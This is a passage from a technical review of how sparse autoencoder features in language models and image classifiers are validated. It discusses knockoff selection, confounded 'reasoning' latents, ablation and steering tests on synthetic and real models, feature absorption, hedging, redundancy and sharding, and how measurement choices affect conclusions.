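A more recent proposal applies a correction directly to the choice of latents. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs, which are artificial decoys. Each latent gets a decoy that has the same correlations with the other latents but that the computer generates without looking at the labels. A regression then predicts the label from all the latents and decoys together, and each latent's score is

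W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its decoy|.

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its decoy, and its score W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with scores below −t therefore estimates how many useless latents have scores above t. The method picks the smallest t for which this estimate, plus one, is at most a chosen fraction of the number of latents with scores above t.

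Enkhbayar applied this method to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an SAE with 32,768 latents at one layer of Pythia-70M. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. The method selected 129 of them, with a threshold t of 0.158. Under the selection rule, this means at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second does not follow, because knockoffs test whether a latent improves the prediction when all the other latents are already available. If two latents carry the same information about sentiment, neither adds much to the other, so both can fail the test even though both are related to sentiment.

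The test may also have been weak. In the version Enkhbayar used, if any of the 512 latents are near-duplicates, every decoy has to resemble its original closely, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The scores suggest that some informative latents failed. Useless latents should score positive about as often as negative, but 332 scores were positive and at most 180 were negative. The surplus of about 150 is a rough estimate of how many latents add something. The test selected 129, of which up to 10% may be false. The estimate is only modestly higher, but it does not count redundant latents that are related to sentiment.

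The 10% guarantee is approximate, because the decoys follow a Gaussian distribution, whereas SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. The method can reduce the number of chance findings in a list of candidates, but Enkhbayar did not ablate or steer any latents, so he did not test which of the selected ones would change the model's behaviour.

### Confounding does not shrink with more data

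A larger sample shrinks chance correlations but doesn't shrink confounded ones. Texts that contain reasoning also contain "wait", "therefore" and "let's break this down". A latent that detects any of these phrases will separate reasoning from other text in a sample of any size and pass every correction described above.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026) compared latents' activations on 1,000 texts with step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 latents with the largest differences. In the main results, the average difference for these latents was between 0.7 and 1.0 standard deviations. With this many texts and latents, chance would produce a maximum difference of about 0.2, so it does not explain these associations.

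Ma and colleagues then took the words and short phrases that activated each latent most strongly and inserted a few of them into the ordinary texts. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents by at least 0.2 standard deviations, depending on the combination. In the 14 combinations in the main results, 44% of the latents had a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, and 26% had a negligible one. The researchers tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each latent by its strongest response. The strongest of several noisy responses tends to overstate the true effect, so the counts of small effects are probably somewhat too high.

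For the latents that did not respond to inserted words, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, searched for counterexamples in up to ten rounds. It wrote texts without reasoning that might activate the latent, and rewrote reasoning texts to stop the latent from activating while keeping their meaning. It found both kinds of counterexample for all 248 latents examined, and none of the latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

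The standard is demanding. A search designed to find exceptions might find some for most features that researchers consider useful, and a model could plausibly represent reasoning partly through the words that accompany it. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single latents, since information about reasoning may be spread over many. Still, the results rule out the usual inference that a latent represents reasoning because it is more active on reasoning text.

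Ma and colleagues offer a reason why SAEs would favour such words. Suppose reasoning text has one constant element of size 1, such as the word "wait", and a remainder that varies from text to text. The remainder also has size 1, but it is spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 each. In an idealised SAE, a sparsity penalty of strength λ subtracts λ/2 from each latent's value and sets values below λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, the word keeps a value of 0.8, while their theorem implies that at most about 5% of the remainder's energy survives. The calculation leaves out how SAEs train, so it shows only that sparsity could have this effect.

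Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with three of the top latents, adding each at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with the three latents. On competition mathematics, it fell for two of the latents and stayed the same for the third. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but two of the falls on the science questions are large. The latents clearly can affect the model's answers, but amplifying them at this strength did not improve its reasoning.

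### How much chance explains

To find out how many strongly associated features have a matching effect, researchers have to select features on one set of data and intervene on another. The SAE experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* does this with four SAEs, trained on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It used 60% of the text to train the SAEs, 20% to choose features and 20% to test them.

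The concept for each feature was a particular next token. Enrichment measured how much more often that token came next when the feature was active than in general, and the experimenters took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE. They ablated each feature by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream, then checked whether the model got worse at predicting the associated token. They counted the damage as concept-specific if it was at least 1.96 standard errors greater for that token than for other tokens. For each selected feature, they also ablated up to three controls with similar firing rates and activation strengths but different associated tokens.

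Of the 600 selected features, 191 could not be tested because their token was too rare in the final part of the text, and 4 had no suitable control. Among the remaining 405, 45% had a concept-specific effect, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 29 to 58 percentage points. The share of features with an effect ranged from 24% to 58% across SAEs. Counting the untestable features as failures would lower the overall figure to 31%.

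Because the control rate is low, chance and the general disruption caused by ablation explain almost none of the 45%. The exact control rate depends on the experimenters' design choices, but the gap was also large in an initial run, before they changed the design, when the figures were 46% and 7%. The concepts tested were unusually close to the model's output. A feature associated with the next token can change the prediction more directly than one associated with truthfulness or reasoning, so the success rate could well be lower for more abstract concepts.

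The other 55% may include effects that the test missed. To measure its sensitivity, the experimenters ablated directions computed from the gradient of the token's logit, which should affect the token by construction. On Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions. On the same model, 40% of enriched features passed the test and none of the controls did. Correcting for the 10% missed would raise the 40% only to about 44%, though ordinary features may have weaker effects than gradient directions and so be harder to detect. On Pythia-410M, ablating the gradient directions often harmed other predictions more than the intended one (in 93% of cases at one layer), so the check could not validate the test on that model.

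Chance associations probably don't explain most of the failures. Among the testable features, the median enrichment was about 55, and each token had to occur at least 60 times in the text used for selection. Part of the shortfall comes from the choice of intervention. When the experimenters activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests, although the activation test had no matched controls. The other 30% had a strong association but no detected effect in either test. Redundancy may explain some of these.

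## Experiments in which the true features are known in advance

When ablating a strongly associated feature in a language model does nothing, either the model doesn't use that feature or the test missed its effect. It is hard to tell which, because nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses. Some researchers therefore create artificial activations or train small networks whose features they chose. They can then check whether an SAE found those features, and whether a test gives good scores to an SAE that is correct by construction.

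### Tests that mark down a perfect SAE

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this check on several tests for comparing SAEs. The activations came from the generator described in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Each activation is a sum of a few dozen directions, drawn from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and added a perfect SAE, whose latents were 4,096 of the true features with their exact values.

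One test starts with a probe that has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature, such as gender when the task is to recognise a profession. The experimenter ablates the ten latents most associated with that feature and measures how much of the bias disappears. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin ablated 500 latents instead of ten, SAEs whose directions matched the true ones more closely tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64), possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the irrelevant feature, so ablating many more also removes useful information.

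Another ablation test had almost no correlation with true quality at its standard setting. A test that involves no intervention, and measures how well a few latents can classify a feature, did better. Its correlations were 0.48 to 0.87 for features that the SAEs could be expected to represent at least in part. Artificial activations have no later layers to run, so both ablation tests measure damage to a probe instead of effects on a language model's output. The results show that a bad score can be the fault of the test, but not that ablation is a poor way to measure those effects.

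### How many true features an SAE finds

SAEs also miss many features. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. Some features were far more common than others, as in real text. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. It was a TopK SAE, which keeps the k highest latent values for each input and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising the use of latents. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so a researcher searching for a rare concept may find only latents that represent something related.

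*SynthSAEBench* reports a similar gap between SAEs and probes. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of 0.88 at detecting the features its latents matched, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on labels. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, with a maximum of 1. Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, so concepts with a more complicated shape can't explain the gap.

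*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports an even worse result. Its toy model had 64 dimensions and 500 features, and 50 of the features affected the output. SAEs recovered none of those 50 in any of 24 runs, even though a cosine similarity of 0.3 counted as a match. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) But a few hundred random directions would match most of the 50 at that threshold by chance, so the matching procedure may be the reason none were found.

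### Ablating and steering known features

Finding the right direction does not guarantee that an intervention will work. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a small network with 32 input features, each absent 95% of the time. The network compresses them into eight numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild them with

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training put more weight on some features than others, and the network kept 22 and dropped the other ten. The columns of W give the true direction of every feature.

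Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on h, including a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. The matching step paired each true feature with the latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to it, ignoring the sign. A match of at least 0.90 counted as a recovery. Bal then presented each feature alone, set its matched latent to zero and ran the rest of the network. The ablation specificity is

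drop in the target feature's output ÷ average absolute change in the other features' outputs.

A specificity of 100 means that ablating the latent reduced the target feature by 100 times as much as it changed a typical other feature. A value near 1 means that the ablation caused only general disruption. If the latent is never active when its feature is present, the ablation has nothing to remove, and Bal calls the latent inert.

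In the good SAE, all 22 features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.90, and the median specificity was about 134. Two of the 22 matches (9%) were inert, even though their cosine similarities were above 0.999. In the poor SAE, 18 features had a match above 0.90, and three of those matches (17%) were inert.

These figures come from a repeat of the experiment under stricter numerical settings. The paper's abstract gives a much higher share, 77%, because 17 of the 22 matches in the poor SAE were inert in the first run. However, only one of those 17 had a cosine similarity above 0.90, so the other 16 were not recoveries by Bal's standard. The poor SAE's recovery rate also rose from an average of 11% over three earlier training runs to 82% in the repeat. With so much variation in one small network, the percentages are weak evidence of how common inert matches are elsewhere. The individual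 cases are more useful because Bal could trace their causes.

### Wrong signs and inactive encoders

All five inert matches in the repeat paired a feature with a latent that points in the opposite direction. Features 1 and 8, for example, point in almost exactly opposite directions, which lets a network save space if the two rarely occur together. Latent 78 in the good SAE points along feature 1. It is active whenever feature 1 appears alone, and ablating it has a specificity of 535. If the sign is ignored, the same latent also matches feature 8, with a cosine similarity of 0.9997. But an SAE latent can't take a negative value, so latent 78 is never active for feature 8, and ablating it has no effect on that feature.

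Steering with the same latent does work. When Bal forced it to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose with a specificity of 310. In the other four cases, steering had a specificity of 143 to 261 and ablation had a specificity of zero. So an ablation with no effect doesn't prove that a direction is useless for control. A researcher could also easily avoid the mismatch by keeping the sign, which would rule out latent 78 as a match for feature 8.

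Bal's first steering code had a sign error because it always pushed latents in the positive direction. In a check on a latent with a negative match, this drove the target output below zero, where the ReLU clipped it, so the measured effect was exactly zero even though the latent's direction was right.

Competition in the encoder can also make latents inert. The cosine similarity compares decoder directions, but the encoder decides when a latent is active, and in a TopK SAE a latent with the right decoder direction can often stay inactive because other latents have larger activations. Bal considers this the main cause of the 17 inert matches in the first run. In the repeat, one match with a cosine similarity of 0.924 was so close to both cut-offs that it counted as recovered but inert on Windows and not on Linux. Checking how often a latent is active when its concept is present would reveal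 both problems before any intervention.

Bal also applied the method to a published SAE for GPT-2, with 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, one of those latents was inert, and the median specificity was 1.6. The true directions in GPT-2 are unknown, so Bal estimated them from mean differences between eight prompts with each concept and eight without. The low specificity could reflect poor estimates as easily as poor latents.

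### Feature absorption

The word "short" starts with S, so a model that represents both facts uses the "starts with S" direction whenever it uses the "short" direction. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, an SAE with a latent for each would represent the word with two latents at a value of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions can represent the word just as accurately with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that includes "starts with S", together with a general "starts with S" latent that is inactive on this word.

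In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present. They named this effect "feature absorption".

The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B, in a task where the model names the first letter of a word. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with an S probe, but it was about five times as active as the first latent usually is. Ablating it affected the model's choice of letter far more than ablating any other latent.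 Removing the probe's direction from this latent before ablating it eliminated the effect.

Ablating the general latent on "short" would do nothing, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter. Steering with the "short" latent would also add "starts with S". In the toy model, the general latent still had the correct decoder direction, so it could be useful for steering even though it doesn't always activate when it should.

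### Feature hedging

An SAE with too few latents has a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call feature hedging. In their simplest example, an SAE has one latent for two perpendicular features. Feature 1 is present in 25% of inputs, and feature 2 is present in a fifth of those inputs and no others. The latent learned a mixture, with about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, although ideally it would represent only feature 1.

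The mixture reduces the reconstruction error. If the latent points exactly along feature 1, the SAE misses feature 2 completely in 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Ignoring the SAE's bias terms, the best single direction contains 0.24 parts of feature 2 for each part of feature 1 and lowers the error to 0.038. It reconstructs inputs with feature 1 alone slightly less accurately, but inputs with both features much more accurately.

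Steering with this latent would add some of feature 2 along with feature 1. Ablating it when both are present would remove some of feature 2 but leave most of it. If the features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of feature 2, so steering towards feature 1 would suppress feature 2. These effects follow from the latents' directions. The experiments measured what the latents had learned but did not steer a model.

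Adding latents reduces hedging but makes absorption more likely. To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but SAEs with 65,536 still had some.

### Steering when concepts are correlated

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, moved from artificial activations to real models with labelled text. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). By repeating some sentences, they could control how strongly two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

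The first measure is the correlation between each concept and its most correlated latent, averaged over concepts. The other measures use a classifier that predicts concepts from latents. Disentanglement is high if each latent helps predict only one concept, and completeness is high if each concept depends on only one latent. Informativeness measures whether the concepts can be predicted at all, and explicitness measures whether a simple classifier is enough. The averaged correlations were far from ideal, and supervised probes usually did much better. Completeness was also low, since a concept was typically spread over about ten latents. But the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness.

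Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective, with weak effects as the main risk. For each concept, they set the most correlated latent to five times its highest activation and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in log-odds for every concept. They defined

selectivity = |change in the target| ÷ sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|.

Steering usually moved the target in the intended direction but also moved other concepts. The table gives the average selectivity at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 in the SAE's training data. Shift SAEs are trained on differences between pairs of activations.

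| SAE design | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

At a selectivity of 0.3, the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense" or "news", so each side effect averages roughly 40% of the intended effect. A stronger correlation between concepts did not consistently reduce selectivity. But the experimenters correlated only two values at a time, so an average over all concepts could hide an effect on those two.

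The high scores did not predict selective steering because they measure what can be inferred about the input from a latent's activity, while the effect of steering depends on how later layers respond to the latent's decoder direction. A latent can be active only on science sentences and still shift sentiment when a researcher amplifies it.

Each latent had side effects of its own, and interactions between latents don't explain them. When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects. That match is nearly guaranteed for the shift SAEs, because the edit and the linear probe are both at the final layer, but it is informative for the other designs.

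Some of the side effects may come from the steering method. Five times the highest natural activation is a very strong edit, and probes may be inaccurate on activations so far outside their normal range. The scores also came from probes rather than the model's behaviour, so they don't show how much the generated text would have changed. A different selection rule might also have found better latents, since the best individual latents were more selective than the averages suggest.

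### From known features to large models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design is unlikely to work on a real model if it fails on data in which every feature is a direction. Their argument depends on artificial data being easier in every respect, which may not be true. For example, features placed at random could interfere with each other more than features that a network has arranged during training. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the designers of these experiments have to guess. They may also leave out something important that they don't know about.

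The artificial activations have no later layers, and Bal's network has only one step after the point of intervention. Neither can show how an edit would propagate through the many layers of a deep model, or how often several latents share one concept in a real model. The sentences that Mueller and colleagues used pass through real models, but the known labels describe the text, not the features the model uses to represent tense or sentiment. A failed intervention could again mean either a wrong feature or a wrong test.

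## Removing one feature when others carry the same information

Suppose that two features, a and b, both equal 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Later layers combine them into the output

min(1, a + b),

so either feature alone is enough to produce the behaviour. When the concept is present, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Removing a lowers the sum to 1 but leaves the output at 1, and the same happens if b is removed instead. Removing both lowers the output to 0. On an input without the concept, adding either feature raises the output from 0 to 1.

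A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing it where the concept is present also removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it where the concept is absent produces the behaviour. In this example, which is the simplest form of redundancy, each feature is sufficient and neither is necessary, although the behaviour requires at least one of them.

The table compares this network with two others in which a and b are also equal on every natural input. The first three result columns start from an input with the concept, where the output is 1, and the last starts from an input without it, where the output is 0.

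| Output | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both | Add a alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b): either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: later layers ignore a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a × b: the model needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing feature a has no effect if feature b can replace it or if later layers don't use a. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a feature is unused. Removing both features doesn't distinguish between these two cases, because the output falls to 0 in both. Adding a alone does distinguish between them, and so does removing a after removing b.

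Subtracting the two separate drops from the joint drop measures redundancy. The result is 1 for min(1, a + b), 0 when later layers don't use a, and −1 when the output requires both features. Ranking features by attribution would miss the redundant pair because, when both are active, a tiny change to either leaves the sum well above 1, so both gradients are zero.

Later components can also hide the effect of an ablation by compensating for it, which is called self-repair. Redundancy can hide the effect without this compensation, because ablating a does not change the value of b.

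### Selective units and repeated erasure

Researchers found this problem in image classifiers before SAEs existed. A unit is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class of image, such as cats, than to others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos et al., 2018) tested whether selectivity predicts how much damage an ablation does. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, so ablating more selective parts of the network tended to do less damage.

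*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that a follow-up study confirmed the finding for single units, but that selectivity appeared beneficial when the experimenters ablated many units cumulatively. Redundancy could explain the difference, because a network with ten cat detectors may perform almost as well after losing one.

Leavitt and Morcos also pointed out that ablating single units in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units, so they penalised selectivity during training instead. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need class selectivity, and learning it sometimes made them worse. Redundancy therefore probably does not fully explain the weak link between selectivity and importance.

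In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to remove gender from word vectors by deleting the direction a classifier used to predict it. A new classifier could often still predict gender better than chance, so they repeated the deletion. Amnesic probing later used the same repeated deletion on BERT.

If a concept must be deleted repeatedly, the information is probably stored in many places, but the number of deletions needed also depends on which directions are chosen. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 repeated deletions of gender directions with a single deletion based on class averages. The single deletion removed gender about as well and changed fewer of the similarities between unrelated words.

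In a network with a copied neuron, the activation is (X, X), and a probe might read only the first neuron. Deleting that probe's direction leaves X in the second neuron, where another probe can find it. The mean difference points along (1, 1), so deleting it removes X from both neurons. So the number of deletions a method needs is a poor measure of how many separate features carry a concept.

### Groups of latents in language models

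Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, measured necessity and sufficiency separately for four relations between words: synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy (a more general term, as "animal" is for "dog"), and hyponymy (a more specific term, as "beagle" is for "dog"). They trained a linear probe to identify the relation from SAE latents, then picked the latents with the largest probe weights for each relation.

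In Llama 3.1 8B, each set had 256 latents. To test sufficiency, Diera and Scherp injected a set into sentences about unrelated words and measured the net share in which the probe switched to the set's relation. To test necessity, they ablated the set in sentences where the relation held and counted how often the probe stopped predicting it. The margin is the probe's score for the correct relation minus its highest score for any other relation, in standardised units.

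| Relation | Switches after injection | Losses after ablation | Change in margin after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 79% | 62% | −0.49 |
| Hyponymy | 75% | 41% | −0.94 |
| Hypernymy | 69% | 35% | −0.18 |
| Synonymy | 66% | 24% | −0.35 |

Random sets of the same size had less than a tenth of these effects. Injection worked more often than ablation for every relation, which is consistent with other latents carrying some of the same information. Diera and Scherp conclude that hypernymy is spread redundantly over many latents, while hyponymy depends on a compact set.

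The margins support that contrast much better than the losses do. The losses differ by only six percentage points, and a probe can lose only answers it originally got right. Probes on the full activations reached 75% accuracy for hypernymy and 84% for hyponymy, so hypernymy's lower starting accuracy could explain the gap. All of these effects are changes in a probe's answers. They indicate how information about the relations is distributed, but not necessarily how the model uses it.

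*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured Gemma-2-2B's own answers on tasks it has to work out from its prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to pairs of trigger words, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell", and the model has to label a new list of words that contains one of the pairs.

Their selection rule used only association. It picked latents that were active at the final token on at least 90% of all prompts and consistently active across different sets of labels. Nine of the roughly 65,000 latents in a TopK SAE qualified. The experimenters had kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the nine latents together cut it to 18.4%. Removing nine random latents with similar activation frequencies and strengths left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 random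 sets.

Removing the chosen sets did more damage than removing random ones in all 12 combinations of four tasks and three SAE designs, always by more than four standard deviations of the random results. Some effects were small, though. Removing five copying-linked latents from a ReLU SAE left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random sets.

A simple association was therefore enough to find groups of latents that are necessary for these tasks. The joint ablation doesn't show how much each latent in a group contributes. The nine latents might be able to substitute for one another, or one might be essential and the other eight irrelevant, so Hoang and colleagues do not claim that each latent is necessary.

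### One concept divided between contexts

Redundant features may not be active at the same time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes "feature sharding", in which several latents have nearly the same decoder direction but respond in different contexts. For example, an SAE might learn one latent for colour in one kind of sentence and another for colour elsewhere. In feature absorption, by contrast, a specific latent activates in place of a general one in some cases.

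In Zhang and Wang's example from Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The latents' decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in the sample of text they were active 316 and 57 times, and both were active together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added each direction, at equal length, in 18 prompts where neither latent was naturally active. This raised the logit of one chosen next word, "aim", by an average of 0.56 for the first direction and 0.61 for the second. Across the measured outputs, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

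In this situation an ablation can succeed wherever the latent is active and still leave the concept intact in most text. A researcher who removes the "the" latent and tests the model on sentences with "whose" will see no effect. This is only one pair, but near-duplicate directions are common enough to matter. Among pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions. The most prominent latents, the quarter that contributed most to total activation, had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent.

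In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant character and the roles that users assign to it. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it, so they chose steering over ablation. They suggest that several latents can share one representation, and that the model can also recover information from other tokens after an edit removes it from one. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper gives no figures for the check, and some of the latents may have had no role in the behaviour.

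Steering tests whether a feature is sufficient to produce an effect, so other features that carry the same information can't hide that effect. But steering can give false positives. Danilov and colleagues added each latent's direction, with both positive and negative signs, at twice its peak activation. As a control, they steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers. Between 40% and 72% of these also changed the generated text consistently enough to pass the test. Most of the random effects had no clear theme, and none brought out the assistant character as some of the latents did. So a consistent effect at this strength is weak evidence by itself, and the content of the effect matters more.

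### Single ablations that do have an effect

Ablating a single feature sometimes works, because redundancy is not universal. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an unusually simple kind of latent, whose decoder direction lines up with the vector for a single token, such as a word. They ablated these latents one at a time in Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek models and measured the logit of the matching token. In 178 of 208 combinations of SAE and layer, the logit fell significantly more than it did when they ablated control latents with similar activation strengths.

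Many of the effects were small. For latents that matched ordinary nouns, the logit fell by 0.06 on average, and only 13% of latents changed it by more than 0.1. For latents that matched numbers, the average fall was 0.52, and 58% changed the logit by more than 0.1.

Cho and colleagues also checked how often a token kept roughly the same rank among possible next tokens, as read directly from the edited layer. They counted a token as recovered if its rank number at most doubled, with some leeway near the top. This happened for 96–98% of latents from LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs for Llama models, and for 62–71% of latents from the GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma 2. They take high recovery as a sign that other latents carry the same information, but recovery would also be high if the latent contributed little.

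Different base models could also explain the gap between the two collections. A comparison on Gemma-3-1B alone avoids this problem. Recovery was 91% with one type of SAE and 68% with another, so how redundant a concept looks depends partly on the SAE.

The same kind of ablation can look effective when measured by the token's logit but harmless when measured by its rank. In a separate check on LlamaScope latents, 88% of ablations lowered the token's logit, and 70% changed it by more than 0.1.

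### Which token the experimenter measures

A latent is usually active at many tokens, but experimenters often measure its effect only where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the SAE determines this position, so two SAEs for the same model may lead an experimenter to measure at different tokens. To find out how much this matters, he trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, changing one training choice in each. All six had the same starting values, so latent 500, for example, started as the same direction in each.

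Any two of these SAEs had the same most active token for only 13.9% of latents, compared with 3.5% by chance. When Noël increased the amount of text 16-fold, agreement fell from 18.1% to 10.0%, because there were more tokens that could be the most active. Agreement was higher among published SAEs from Google, but no pair agreed on more than 48% of the latents that Noël could match between them.

Noël measured each ablation's effect by how far it shifted the model's next-token probabilities. In an early analysis, differences between tokens for the same latent and SAE accounted for 67.4% of the variation in these effects, and differences between latents accounted for 16.9%. A latent's activation strength and its place in the text explained almost none of the variation between tokens, so a researcher can't easily predict where the effect will be large. Ablating a latent at one token could have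 no measurable effect even though ablating it elsewhere has a clear one.

Because the SAEs disagreed so much, an early version of the paper concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent. Noël withdrew that conclusion after measuring all six SAEs at the same tokens. The share of variation due to disagreement about individual latents fell from 7.6% to roughly zero. On Gemma-3-1B it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under a different rule for choosing the shared tokens.

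Editing only one position also leaves the information intact at the others. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied an image classifier that divides each picture into 49 locations, and chose eight latents that responded to parts such as landing gear or fuselage windows. Suppressing a latent at its most active location lowered the correct class's logit by an average of 0.007. Suppressing it at all 49 lowered the logit by 0.098, and no prediction changed. Much of the difference arises because the network averages the 49 locations immediately afterwards, so a change at one location counts for only a 49th.

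Blurring the image around the most active location lowered the logit by 4.5, compared with 1.1 for a random area, and changed 22% of predictions. The latents were therefore active on parts of the image that the classifier relies on. But blurring removes everything in the area, including what other latents detect there, so it is closer to ablating a group of features than to removing one.

The size of the edit also complicates these experiments, because setting a latent to zero is a larger edit when the latent is more active. Noël compared rarely active latents from a trained SAE with similar latents from an untrained random one. The typical effect of the trained latents was 0.68 times that of the random latents, but 1.69 times after he divided each effect by the length of the edit. Both differences were statistically significant, so dividing by edit length was enough to reverse the conclusion.

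### Averages that hide opposite effects

If ablating a latent raises the correct answer's logit by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is zero. An average can also make a narrow effect look general, because a change of 1 on a tenth of prompts has the same average as a change of 0.1 on all of them.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes two real cases. In the first, a model reads about two people, sees one name again, and has to supply the other. A latent seemed important on average but was involved in only one of the two possible orders of the names. In the second, steering a model on questions about gun rights produced a smooth average increase in the intended answer but had the opposite effect on a substantial fraction of individual questions.

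Hoang and colleagues looked for this kind of variation systematically by removing the same latent in many prompts and comparing the resulting changes across all logits. Few latents changed the logits in a consistent direction. The effects of latents linked to facts about cities often fell along a few directions, while the effects of those linked to copying and similar operations were mostly scattered.

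One would expect a latent that helps with copying to have scattered effects. Removing it lowers the logit of whichever word the model should copy, and that word differs from prompt to prompt. The average change for any fixed word would be close to zero, but accuracy would still fall. Tracking the correct answer on each prompt, and reporting the spread of effects as well as the average, avoids mistaking a near-zero average for no effect.

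### The limits of removing many features at once

Removing more features makes it less likely that backups will hide an effect, but it also does more general damage. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each repeated deletion of the kind used in *Null It Out* shortens the activation vectors, and enough deletions reduce them to zero. If an experimenter removes enough features, the model will fail at any task, even if those features had nothing to do with the task.

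Random control sets are essential, and they need to match the chosen set in more than size. The sets used by Hoang and colleagues also matched it in how often and how strongly the latents were active, but the combined edit could still differ. Nine edits of equal length move the activation nine times as far as one edit if they all point the same way, but only three times as far if they are perpendicular to each other. Redundant latents may well have similar directions, so a random set could cause less damage simply because its edits add up to a smaller change. Comparing the length of the combined edit for each set would reveal this.

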